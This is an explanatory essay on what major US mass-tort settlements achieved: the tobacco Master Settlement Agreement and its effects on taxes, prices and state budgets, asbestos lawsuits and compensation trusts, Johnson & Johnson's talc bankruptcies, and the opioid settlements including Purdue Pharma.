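The litigation might also have affected state cigarette taxes. States could have treated the settlement as a substitute for these taxes, or the lawsuits could have weakened the industry's political influence and made higher taxes easier to pass. Sloan and Trogdon's *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* compared state taxes from 1990 to 2002, controlling for factors such as budget balances, party control, smoking rates and neighboring states' taxes. It found that cigarette taxes were about 10 cents a pack higher after the settlement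 than in 1990–1992. The paper used beer taxes as a comparison, because beer also carries health risks but had not faced similar lawsuits, and found no significant increase in them.

This is reasonable evidence that the lawsuits helped, but the settlements covered every state at almost the same time, so there were no unaffected states for comparison. Sloan and Trogdon also had only four years of data after the MSA, and the largest tax increases came in 2002, when many states were short of money. They could not fully separate the effects of the MSA from those of other events in those years, including damaging revelations about the industry.

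They also found that cigarette prices were 76 cents a pack higher than in 1990–1992, over and above the effect of taxes, so smokers paid more than the full cost of the settlement. When a state raised its tax by $1 a pack, the price rose by $1.38.

The MSA also paid for "truth", a national advertising campaign that presented the tobacco industry to teenagers as manipulative. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated it in 2005 using annual surveys of about 50,000 students from 1997 to 2002. They compared smoking trends in areas where the advertisements had reached more young people with trends in areas where they had reached fewer. Smoking among students fell from 25.3 to 18.0 percent between 1999 and 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22 percent of that decline, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. Places with heavy exposure may have differed in other ways, but this is some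 of the better evidence for the effect of any single part of the settlement. The main contributions to the campaign stopped after 2003 because the companies had to continue them only if the signatories held at least 99.05 percent of the market, and they held less.

About 24 percent of American adults smoked in 1998. The figure is now nearly 10 percent, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. If the MSA reduced smoking by 5 percent from its 1998 level, it accounts for little more than one percentage point of that 14-point decline. Its effect on young people should add to this over time, because most smokers start before they are 20. Any taxes that the lawsuits made possible should also add to it.

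Other causes must account for most of the rest. Cigarette consumption per person fell by about 1.2 percent a year in the two decades before the MSA, although it leveled off after 1994. Between 1998 and 2008, 45 states raised their cigarette taxes, 20 of them by $1 or more, much more than the settlement added to the price of a pack. More than half the states have also banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars.

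### What happened to the companies

The tobacco companies that signed the settlement did fairly well financially. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, calculated that $100 invested in tobacco companies at the start of 1999 was worth $162 at the end of 2002, compared with $112 in similar industries and $73 in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Profits from US cigarette sales were higher than the pre-settlement trend predicted, but not significantly different from their 1990–1998 average.

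The settlements cost the companies about 40 cents a pack in 1999. The price rose by 73 cents between 1998 and 1999, or by 64 cents after accounting for larger discounts. Sloan and colleagues suggest that because a few large sellers faced the same new cost at once, each could raise its price without much fear that the others would undercut it. They add that the companies might have gained even more without the litigation. Part of the rise in tobacco shares may reflect investors' relief that the state suits were over, and the shares look stronger against the S&P 500 because technology shares collapsed in those years.

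This is a poor result for deterrence, because the companies' customers bore most of the cost. But the settlement did change the companies' legal position. The published documents helped smokers begin to win cases and collect damages. In 2000 a Florida jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages in a class action. An appeal court overturned the award, but thousands of class members could use some of the jury's findings in their own suits.

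Some economists had feared that the MSA would reduce competition. Advertising wins customers partly from rivals, so all the companies could save money by agreeing to advertise less. Antitrust law forbids such an agreement, but the marketing bans could legally have the same effect. To test this, Viscusi and Hersch used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index barely changed, from 3,327 in 1998 to 3,336 in 2005, even though R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson had merged in the meantime. Small discount brands gained market share despite the escrow laws.

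Cigarette companies spent more on marketing after the settlement, and a larger share went to price promotions. In 2005 dollars, total spending rose from $8.0 billion in 1998 to $13.0 billion in 2005. The share spent on discounts, coupons and offers such as two packs for the price of one rose from 76 to 93 percent. Spending on everything else fell from about $1.9 billion to less than $0.8 billion, including a drop in outdoor advertising from $353 million to $10 million, so the bans did remove a great deal of visible advertising. However, Sloan and colleagues found that advertising, excluding coupons and promotions, had been declining before the settlement and stayed close to its earlier trend through 2001.

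Viscusi and Hersch think that counting discounts as advertising is misleading, and that discounts are aimed at people who can legally buy cigarettes. That is fair as accounting. But if the settlement reduces smoking mainly by raising prices, a company that spends billions on discounts is weakening that effect.

### Where the money went

The Master Settlement Agreement does not require states to spend any of the payments on health. The federal government could have set conditions on the spending, because it pays more than half of Medicaid's costs and had a legal claim to part of the money. In 1999 Congress gave up that claim and let the states spend the money as they liked.

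Between 2000 and 2005, the states allocated $56 billion from settlement payments and from bonds backed by future payments. About 30 percent went to health care of all kinds, 23 percent to filling budget gaps, and 3.5 percent to tobacco control. Tennessee put all its money toward balancing its budget. Kentucky, which grows tobacco, still puts half its money into agriculture and none specifically into preventing smoking (*Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*, lexingtonky.news).

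The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculates that the states are spending $728.6 million in fiscal year 2026 on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit. That is 3.4 percent of the $21.7 billion they collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes, a share that has hardly changed in twenty years. It is also 22 percent of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends, and only Maine meets the recommendation. Tobacco companies spend nearly twelve times as much on marketing as the states spend on these programs. Federal help is also disappearing. The American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control 2026* (2026) describes the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health as effectively dismantled.

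Health groups call this a broken promise. The attorneys general had presented the settlement as a way to protect children, but they signed an agreement that let state legislatures spend the money on other things. Defenders of the MSA reply that higher cigarette prices were themselves the public health gain, however the states spent the proceeds. The Massachusetts figures give them a strong case, since the projected health benefit was about 15 times the payments and did not depend on how the state spent them. The results of the "truth" campaign suggest that spending more on prevention would have added to that benefit.

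Gruber and colleagues agreed that a legislature could have achieved the same result with an ordinary tax and without the lawyers, but they thought a large federal tax increase was unlikely at the time. They estimated the present value of the states' legal fees at $5.8 billion, roughly 5 percent of the value of the payments, which is a small share compared with ordinary tort cases. By that standard, the MSA was an efficient way to raise the price of cigarettes by 45 cents, though the increase was modest compared with the $1.50 that public health officials had wanted. Viscusi and Hersch object more to the method, because a few officials and companies negotiated in private what amounts to a tax.

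### States with a stake in cigarette sales

The settlement's payments to states fall when smoking falls. Many states came to rely on this money sooner by selling bonds, which gave them cash at once in exchange for some of their future payments. By 2005 they had raised $16 billion this way, including $4.2 billion in New York. The buyers took on much of the risk that Americans would smoke less or that a cigarette company would fail, but New York had to promise to cover any shortfall itself to sell its bonds.

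The conflict of interest became visible in 2003, when an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. A defendant that wants to appeal usually has to post a bond so the plaintiffs can collect if the appeal fails. The court set this one at $12 billion. Philip Morris warned that it might be unable to make its next MSA payment, and the states' tobacco bonds lost 20 percent of their value. California canceled a planned bond sale. Attorneys general from more than 30 states, whose offices had sued Philip Morris a few years earlier, then asked the court to reduce the bond, which it did. The Illinois Supreme Court later threw out the judgment.

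Most states have since passed laws limiting the size of appeal bonds, some written specifically for companies that signed the MSA. Limits are reasonable because a huge bond could force a company to settle a case it would have won on appeal. But they also leave injured people with less security for their judgments, and legislators who depend on tobacco payments are not impartial judges of that tradeoff.

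The settlement gave the states more interest in keeping the tobacco companies solvent than in keeping cigarette sales high, and calling them the industry's partners would be an exaggeration. The payments came to less than 1 percent of revenue in every state but Mississippi, where they were 1.1 percent. States also kept raising cigarette taxes, which reduces smoking and therefore the MSA payments, although the tax usually brings in more than the state loses.

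### The 2009 law and vaping

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996 by treating nicotine as a drug, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that authority. Congress granted the authority in 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Companies now have to report their ingredients to the FDA, which can set standards for what cigarettes contain but cannot ban them outright. The law prohibits fruit, clove and similar flavors, as well as words such as "light" and "mild". It also requires larger warnings, though lawsuits by the companies kept the new picture warnings off packs for more than a decade. Menthol remains legal because the government withdrew the FDA's 2022 proposal to ban it in January 2025.

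Viscusi and Hersch see the 2009 law as completing what the attorneys general had attempted in 1997. Together with the MSA, it achieved most of the earlier deal's public health aims without giving the companies the limits on class actions and punitive damages that they had asked for in return. The law came eleven years after the Senate rejected the McCain bill.

By then e-cigarettes were arriving. The MSA defines a cigarette as a product containing tobacco, so a device that vaporizes liquid nicotine falls outside its payments and marketing bans. Juul launched its product in 2015 with bright social media advertisements featuring young models. The FDA did not extend its rules to e-cigarettes until 2016, and by 2019 more than a quarter of high school students were vaping. States had to sue again. Juul agreed to pay them more than $1.1 billion, according to Tobacco Reporter's *States Shortchange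 Tobacco Prevention* (2024). Youth vaping has since fallen considerably, but over 1.6 million young Americans still use e-cigarettes. The states could not have added Juul to the MSA without the company's consent, whereas an agency can extend its rules to a new product, even if late.

### Canada's plan

Canada reached its own settlement a generation later. Two groups of Quebec smokers filed class actions in 1998, the year of the MSA. In 2015 they won a judgment of about C$15 billion against the country's three main cigarette makers: Imperial Tobacco Canada, JTI-Macdonald, and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges. After an appeal court upheld most of it in 2019, all three companies sought protection from their creditors, which also suspended the provinces' claims for health costs. In March 2025 an Ontario judge approved a plan for them to pay C$32.5 billion.

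The provinces and territories receive about C$24 billion of this over roughly two decades. More than C$4 billion is for the Quebec class actions, with up to C$100,000 for a smoker who developed lung cancer, throat cancer or emphysema. Another C$2.5 billion is for smokers elsewhere in Canada diagnosed between 2015 and 2019, and about C$1 billion goes to a foundation for research on tobacco-related disease. The plan compensates people who were ill better than the MSA, which paid them nothing, but many of the Quebec plaintiffs died during the 27 years the litigation took.

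Health groups, including the Canadian Cancer Society, complained that the plan did little to change the companies' conduct. It contains no targets for reducing smoking and no new limits on marketing. Marketing limits like those in the MSA would have added little, because Canadian law already bans most tobacco advertising and requires plain packaging. The lack of targets is more serious. After the initial payments, the companies pay a share of their profits instead of a fixed amount per pack, and in theory a charge on profits does not change the price at which a company earns the most. The Canadian plan may therefore raise prices less than the MSA did, while giving the provinces a similar interest in the companies' survival.

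## What did asbestos lawsuits and compensation trusts achieve?

Asbestos companies could not raise prices to pay for compensation, because many of the people they had injured fell ill long after sales had collapsed. The cigarette makers paid for their settlement this way, since people kept buying cigarettes.

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and for most of the twentieth century American manufacturers put it in pipe insulation, roofing, floor tiles and brake linings. *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, cites estimates that between 27 and 100 million Americans have had some exposure. Inhaled fibers can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma (cancer of the thin tissue that covers the lungs and lines the chest and abdomen). These diseases usually appear decades after exposure, and most patients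 with mesothelioma die within two years of diagnosis. US asbestos consumption peaked in 1973, and new mesothelioma cases peaked about thirty years later at roughly 2,500 a year.

Mesothelioma is rare in people who were never exposed to asbestos, so a patient who worked with it has little trouble proving that it caused the disease. Patients have more difficulty showing whose asbestos it was, since an insulation worker might have handled a dozen brands over thirty years. Lung cancer is harder to attribute to asbestos, because many of the same workers smoked.

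### Clarence Borel and Johns-Manville

Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas refineries and shipyards from 1936 until 1969, when he became too ill to work. Workers' compensation, the no-fault insurance for injuries at work, generally prevents employees from suing their employer, so Borel sued the companies that made the insulation. He died of mesothelioma before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld a verdict of about $79,000 for his widow.

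The court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, and must warn the people who use its product. It also held that each company whose product had contributed substantially to Borel's disease could be liable for all the damages, since nobody could tell which fibers had made him ill. This was more generous to workers than market-share liability, because a worker could in principle collect the whole amount from one solvent defendant. When one company failed, the others therefore had to pay more.

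Plaintiffs then obtained documents showing that some manufacturers had known of the danger for decades. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, which made brake linings, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Johns-Manville, the largest US producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 with about 16,500 lawsuits pending. It could still pay its ordinary debts, but it expected tens of thousands more claims.

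A trust took over those claims in 1988. It paid the first claimants in full and had nearly run out of cash by 1990. It resumed regular payments in 1995 at 10 percent of each claim's value, so two people with the same disease could receive very different amounts depending on when they fell ill.

Claims kept rising long after most uses of asbestos had ended. The Cato Institute published figures showing that claims against five large defendants grew from 81,000 in 1991 to 222,000 in 1998. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a RAND study by Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005). As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, plaintiffs turned to textile, paper, glass and food companies, whose workers worked near asbestos but did not routinely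 handle it.

About 90 percent of the new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and some evidence suggested that most of these claimants could still carry out daily activities. Some had good reason to file early, because in certain states the time limit for suing started when an X-ray first showed damage. A worker who waited to see whether he got worse could lose his claim. But settling these cases used up money that future cancer patients would need.

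### Two class settlements and a bill

In the 1990s, twenty companies and a group of plaintiffs' lawyers agreed on a schedule of payments for anyone exposed to the companies' products who had not already sued, including people who were not yet ill. There may have been millions of them. The Supreme Court rejected this settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). The same lawyers had negotiated for people who were already ill, who wanted generous payments at once, and for healthy people, who needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation. The agreed payments did not rise with inflation. The Court also doubted that notice of the settlement could mean much to people who might not know they had been exposed.

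In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), the Supreme Court also rejected a $1.535 billion settlement that no class member could leave. Courts allow such settlements when there is too little money to pay every claim, but Fibreboard and its insurers had set the amount by negotiation, and Fibreboard would have kept almost all of its net worth of about $235 million. Justice David Souter called asbestos litigation an "elephantine mass" and asked for national legislation.

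The Court had good grounds in both cases, but future claimants may not have gained from the rulings. Fibreboard's new owner, Owens Corning, went bankrupt in 2000, and by 2013 Fibreboard's trust was paying mesothelioma patients 7.6 percent of the scheduled value of their claims.

Carroll and colleagues count at least 15 bills on asbestos claims that members of Congress had introduced by 2005, none of which had passed. The Fairness in Asbestos Injury Resolution Act came closest. It would have replaced most asbestos lawsuits with a $140 billion fund, financed by defendants and insurers, that paid each mesothelioma patient up to $1.1 million. In February 2006 it got 58 votes in the Senate, two short of what it needed to overcome a budget objection.

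Several groups opposed the fund. Plaintiffs' lawyers thought it was too small, some companies expected to pay more into it than lawsuits would cost them, and some senators feared that taxpayers would have to cover a shortfall. The senators' fear was reasonable, because the sponsors had to predict claims decades ahead and the founders of the Johns-Manville trust had failed to predict them even a few years ahead.

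### How a trust pays a claim

That left bankruptcy as the main way to settle future claims. In 1994 Congress had added section 524(g) to the bankruptcy code, modeled on the Johns-Manville case. It lets a company set up a trust that pays its present and future asbestos claims instead of the company. The bankruptcy filing stops all lawsuits against the company while it negotiates a plan with its creditors. The company then funds the trust with cash, shares or rights to insurance payments. At least 75 percent of the asbestos claimants who vote must approve the plan, and a court-appointed representative negotiates for people who have not yet fallen ill.

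If the judges approve the plan, they issue a channeling injunction, an order that sends every present and future asbestos claim to the trust. The company can then stay in business without facing those claims. This achieves much of what the companies had wanted in *Amchem*, but with a vote and with a separate representative for future claimants.

A patient sends the trust a diagnosis and evidence of exposure to the company's products, such as employment records or a coworker's testimony. She does not have to prove that the company was careless. Each trust has a schedule that gives a dollar value for each disease, and GAO reports that only 2 or 3 percent of claims get an individual valuation instead. Most trusts cannot afford the full value, so they pay a fraction of it:

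payment = scheduled value × payment percentage

The Manville Trust's scheduled value for mesothelioma is $350,000, but the trust pays only a percentage of that. In 2013 it paid 7.5 percent, or $26,250, according to a table in the records of the Pennsylvania General Assembly. By the early 2020s the trust had lowered the percentage to 5.1, which reduced the payment to $17,850. A lawyer who takes 25 percent of that leaves the patient with about $13,400.

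Many patients can claim from several trusts. The Pennsylvania table lists eight, with scheduled values for mesothelioma that add up to $1,185,000. A patient who qualified for all eight in 2013 would have received $154,680, or 13 percent of that total, and could also have sued any still-solvent companies whose products she had used.

The trustees review the percentage from time to time. Setting it too high leaves less for people who fall ill later, as happened with Johns-Manville, while setting it too low means some patients die with money still in the fund. GAO found percentages ranging from 1.1 percent to 100 percent, with a median of 25 percent. Trusts can also limit how much goes to milder conditions each year, and some reserve 80 percent or more of the money for cancer and severe asbestosis.

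### How much reached the injured

Companies and insurers had spent more than $70 billion on asbestos claims by the end of 2002. Carroll and colleagues found that claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar spent, while 31 cents went to defense costs and 27 cents to the claimants' own lawyers and related expenses. Claimants therefore received about $29 billion, or an average of roughly $40,000 each.

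Few claimants got the individual attention they were paying for, although one defense of these costs is that courts consider each person's case individually. Carroll and colleagues call individualized justice in asbestos litigation a myth, because lawyers settled most cases for flat sums and courts sometimes grouped as many as 100 cases in one trial.

Trusts avoid most of the defense costs, and they grew quickly. GAO counted 16 trusts with $4.2 billion in assets in 2000 and 60 with $36.8 billion in 2011. By the end of 2010 they had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims. That averages only about $5,300 a claim, but one person can file many claims, and most claims are for milder conditions. GAO's count is still the fullest official one, because the trusts report separately to different bankruptcy courts and no agency totals their figures. Later compilations often come from interested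 parties, such as Scarcella and Kelso (2013), consultants who have advised defendants and insurers.

### What Garlock found in the trust claims

A patient can claim from trusts and sue solvent companies at the same time. RAND's *Links Between Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts, Tort Cases Examined* (2011) points out that no standard system coordinated the two. A solvent defendant wants the jury to hear about every other product that might have caused the disease, because this can reduce what it owes. The trusts hold some of the evidence about these products, but many release it only with the claimant's permission or under a subpoena.

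Garlock Sealing Technologies, which made asbestos gaskets, went bankrupt in 2010. Claimants' representatives put its remaining liability at $1 billion or more, based largely on what it had paid in past settlements. Garlock argued that those settlements were inflated because plaintiffs had hidden their exposure to other companies' products. Judge George Hodges let Garlock examine 15 settled cases in detail, and in 2014 he found that plaintiffs or their lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' products in all of them. On average, the plaintiffs had disclosed exposure to about two bankrupt companies' products but filed claims with about 19 trusts after settling with Garlock. Hodges estimated Garlock's liability at $125 million.

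The claimants replied that Garlock had picked the 15 cases from thousands, and that trusts accept weaker evidence than juries do. A man may honestly say that he does not remember a brand of insulation and still qualify for payment because he worked at a shipyard that used it. This explains some of the gap, but a difference between two and 19 is hard to explain by memory alone. The ruling is strong evidence that some lawyers concealed exposures, but Hodges acknowledged that the sample was not random, so it is a poor guide to how many did. Garlock and a related company later agreed to pay $480 million, nearly four times the judge's estimate.

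Both sides had already claimed support from GAO's audit. *GAO Deals Major Blow to Asbestos Manufacturers* (2011), from the American Association for Justice, the plaintiffs' lawyers' association, praised the trusts as transparent and protected against fraud. *GAO Report Confirms Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust System Is Broken*, from the Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, accused them of secrecy and of encouraging fraud. The audit does not settle the matter, because GAO relied on the trusts' documents and interviews with their officials and did not check a sample of claims itself. Ohio began requiring plaintiffs to disclose their trust claims in 2012, and more than a dozen states have since done the same.

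### Did the lawsuits reduce asbestos use?

US Geological Survey estimates show how much asbestos Americans used in the years of the main lawsuits and rules. The tonnages here are rounded.

| Year | US consumption (metric tons) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 800,000 | *Borel* decision; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bans most spraying of asbestos fireproofing |
| 1980 | 360,000 | Four years after a stricter workplace limit takes effect |
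| 1982 | 250,000 | Johns-Manville files for bankruptcy |
| 1989 | 55,000 | EPA bans most remaining uses |
| 1991 | 35,000 | Fifth Circuit overturns most of the ban |
| 2000 | 15,000 | Most products still legal |
| 2024 | Under 500 | EPA bans the remaining uses of chrysotile |

Asbestos consumption fell by more than half between 1973 and 1980, when there were still fairly few lawsuits and insurance covered much of their cost. Workplace rules are a more likely cause than lawsuits. The first federal limit, in 1971, allowed 12 fibers per cubic centimeter of air, and by 1976 the limit was 2. Studies of insulation workers had also alarmed unions and customers, and construction slumped twice in the decade.

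Liability is a better explanation for the later decline. Consumption fell by another 78 percent between 1982 and 1989, before any general ban. Insurers were excluding asbestos from their liability policies by the mid-1980s, so a company that kept selling it would have to pay future claims itself. After the court overturned the ban in 1991, companies could still legally sell most asbestos products, but consumption more than halved by 2000.

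Even this evidence is not conclusive. The government cut the workplace limit to 0.2 fibers in 1986, and by then many asbestos products had substitutes. Consumption also fell steeply in Britain, where victims sued much less. Liability probably sped up the decline and helped prevent a recovery after 1991, but we can't tell from the dates by how much. Carroll and colleagues also doubted that the later lawsuits did much to deter anyone. As claims spread to companies with little connection to asbestos, executives could conclude that being sued had little to do with how their companies behaved.

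The ban took 35 years. The Fifth Circuit rejected the 1989 version because EPA had not shown it was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The rule covers some brakes and gaskets and the filters used in making chlorine, and it gives companies several years to phase out some uses. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the ban, then dropped the plan, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal* reports.

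The ban is still in force. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to it. Industry groups had challenged the ban as too strict, and health groups and unions had challenged it as too weak. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning an injury of their own that would entitle them to sue. The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful. Another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule earlier in the year, so the ban may have survived because the industry groups did not document which companies were their members.

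The firefighters' unions cited federal data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population, but the court called their claim of increased risk vague conjecture (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). The ban also does nothing about the asbestos already in buildings, which is what firefighters mostly encounter.

### Bankruptcy for companies that could pay

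Section 524(g) was meant for companies that asbestos claims had overwhelmed, but a company that can pay its claims also benefits from an order that ends its future liability. Some such companies have tried to get this order through a maneuver called the Texas two-step. The company uses a Texas law to split itself in two, with its asbestos liabilities in one half and its business in the other, and the half with the liabilities then files for bankruptcy. The paper company Georgia-Pacific did this in 2017, and by 2025 the new subsidiary holding its asbestos liabilities was still in bankruptcy and had not set up a trust.

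Johnson & Johnson tried to use bankruptcy to resolve lawsuits over its talcum powder. Thousands of women allege that the powder contained asbestos and gave them ovarian cancer. The company denies both claims and has won most of the trials. In 2021 it put its talc liabilities into a subsidiary with no real business, which then filed for bankruptcy. To reassure claimants, the subsidiary had a funding agreement worth up to about $60 billion. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because a subsidiary with that much support was not in financial distress. Johnson & Johnson replaced the agreement with a weaker one and the subsidiary filed again, but a judge dismissed that case within months.

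The third attempt, through a subsidiary called Red River Talc, offered about $9 billion to settle more than 90,000 claims over ovarian and other gynecological cancers. The company reported that 83 percent of voters supported the plan. Christopher Lopez, a federal bankruptcy judge in Texas, rejected it on March 31, 2025. He found in *In re Red River Talc LLC* (2025) that law firms had cast tens of thousands of votes without hearing from their clients or having authority to vote for them. The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes him as saying that the irregularities were "all done to get to 75% at any cost".

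The plan would also have protected more than 700 other companies and organizations, including retailers, according to Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025). The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on the opioid maker Purdue Pharma bars bankruptcy plans from doing this without the claimants' consent. Lopez added that there was "no real company or jobs to save".

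There was still a serious case for the plan. Courts were holding about ten Johnson & Johnson talc trials a year, and at that rate trying 90,000 claims would take 9,000 years. Some women with claims died during the bankruptcy. The plan would have paid claimants fairly soon and set aside money for women who did not yet know they were ill.

Johnson & Johnson went back to fighting the lawsuits. Claims Journal's *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' experts had not directly linked the powder to the cancers, so in July 2026 the federal judge handling about 69,000 of the lawsuits ordered the plaintiffs to show why the court should not dismiss their claims. Days later the company agreed to pay $5.5 billion if at least 95 percent of the remaining claimants take part, according to ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc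 settlement* (2026). It expects to pay up to $3 billion of that in 2027.

Split equally, $5.5 billion among 69,000 people is about $80,000 each, while $9 billion among 90,000 people would have been $100,000 each. The real gap is probably smaller, because some of the $9 billion was for future claimants. The opponents of the bankruptcy kept their right to a trial, but most will probably never have one, and the total on offer is now 39 percent lower.

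The settlement does not cover mesothelioma. Johnson & Johnson says it has settled about 95 percent of the mesothelioma lawsuits, and the rest continue one at a time. Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer* reports that a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9 million in November 2026 in the case of a former talc user who had mesothelioma and a heart condition. The jury found that the company had caused the cancer but not the death.

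## What have the opioid settlements achieved?

Governments brought most of the lawsuits over opioid painkillers, which Johnson & Johnson also sold. Opioids include prescription drugs such as oxycodone as well as heroin and fentanyl. Opioid overdoses have killed more than 900,000 Americans since 1999, and the settlements since 2019 are worth an estimated $57.8 billion, according to the Washington radio station WTOP. Addicted patients sued drugmakers in the early 2000s with little success, because the companies could blame the patient for misusing the drug or the doctor for prescribing it. As with tobacco, that argument works less well against governments.

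### Thousands of suits in one court

In December 2017 the federal cases went to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland as a single multidistrict litigation (MDL). Court News Ohio's *Public Nuisance Lawsuits Cannot Be Pursued Against Pharmacies Selling Prescription Opioids* explains that thousands of local governments and Native American tribes sued the manufacturers, the distributors that shipped pills to pharmacies, and the pharmacy chains that sold them.

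At the first hearing, in January 2018, Polster told the lawyers that he wanted to do something about the epidemic that year and that the country did not need a lot of briefs and trials. The companies did not settle that year, so he scheduled bellwether trials. In October 2019, hours before the first trial was due to start, the three largest distributors and the drugmaker Teva agreed to pay two Ohio counties $260 million. Polster also approved a "negotiation class" of about 34,000 cities and counties that would have voted together on any offer, but an appeals court rejected it in 2020.

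Several defendants had asked Polster to step aside, arguing that his desire for a settlement made him partial, but he refused. The companies had reason to worry because no state's highest court had yet ruled on their main legal defense, that selling a lawful drug cannot be a public nuisance. Federal district courts let most of the nuisance claims go forward, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*. A company could therefore lose several expensive trials before it found out whether the claims were valid.

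### What the companies agreed to

The largest agreements, apart from Purdue Pharma's, were these:

| Companies | Agreed | Payment | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (distributors) | 2021 | Up to $21 billion | 18 years |
| Johnson & Johnson | 2021 | Up to $5 billion | 9 years |
| Teva | 2022 | Up to $4.25 billion | 13 years |
| Allergan | 2022 | Up to $2.37 billion | 7 years |
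| Walgreens | 2022 | Up to $5.7 billion | 15 years |
| CVS | 2022 | Up to $5 billion | 10 years |
| Walmart | 2022 | Up to $3.1 billion | Mostly in the first year |

The companies pay the full amounts only if enough local governments join and release their claims. The totals are also worth less than their face value because the payments are spread over many years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, $21 billion paid by the distributors in equal installments would have been worth about $12 billion in 2021.

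Johnson & Johnson promised not to sell opioids for ten years, which required little change because it had already left the US market. The pharmacy chains agreed to check for suspicious prescriptions. The distributors' terms are the most detailed, and the West Virginia case *City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (Fourth Circuit, 2025) shows the problem they were meant to fix.

Federal rules already required distributors to look for orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). AmerisourceBergen set each pharmacy's monthly limit at three times its average over the previous four months. Between 2007 and 2011, it logged 775 orders above the limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County and reported 16 of them. Distributors often raised the limit when a pharmacy came close to it. In one email, an AmerisourceBergen employee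 warned pharmacies that they were near their limits so they could ask for an increase before the company had to report their orders.

The 2021 settlement forbids distributors to give pharmacies that kind of warning. It also keeps sales staff out of decisions about suspicious orders and requires the three companies to send their shipping data to an independent clearinghouse. A pharmacy that divides its orders among three distributors can look ordinary to each of them, and the excess shows only in the combined total. Most of these terms make the distributors' existing duties more specific, but the settlement also improves enforcement. The DEA had too few people to supervise every company closely, and the states can now take a distributor to court for breaking the agreement.

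### Purdue and the Sackler family

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a long-acting oxycodone pill, in 1996. In 2007 it pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction and paid about $600 million. Between 2008 and 2018 its owners, the Sackler family, received $10.7 billion from the company and used nearly half of it to pay taxes on the company's behalf. When Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, the family therefore had much more money than the company.

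Under a 2021 plan, the Sacklers would have paid about $4.3 billion. In return, nobody could have sued them over opioids, not even people who had never agreed to the plan. Lawyers call this a third-party release, because it protects someone other than the bankrupt company. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, so they did not have to open all their assets to creditors. Nine states, including Maryland, challenged the plan (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Purdue-Sackler $7.4 Billion Opioid Settlement*, 2026), and the family raised its offer to as much as $6 billion.

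The Supreme Court rejected Purdue's bankruptcy plan 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt without the claimants' consent. Congress had made an exception for asbestos in section 524(g), which suggested that courts had no such power in other cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, noting that the creditors who voted had overwhelmingly supported the plan. He argued that without the release from lawsuits, the Sacklers would have no reason to contribute, and the first plaintiffs to win in court might take everything.

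California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026) reports that 55 attorneys general signed a new settlement in June 2025, which took effect on May 1, 2026. It provides at least $7.4 billion, including at least $6.5 billion from the Sacklers. Creditors who refuse the money can still sue the Sacklers.

Creditors who accepted gained fairly little. The increase from $6 billion to $6.5 billion was about 8 percent, less than the roughly 14 percent that two years' interest at 7 percent would have added, though the two plans also had different payment schedules. The main benefit of the ruling was that people who objected kept their right to sue.

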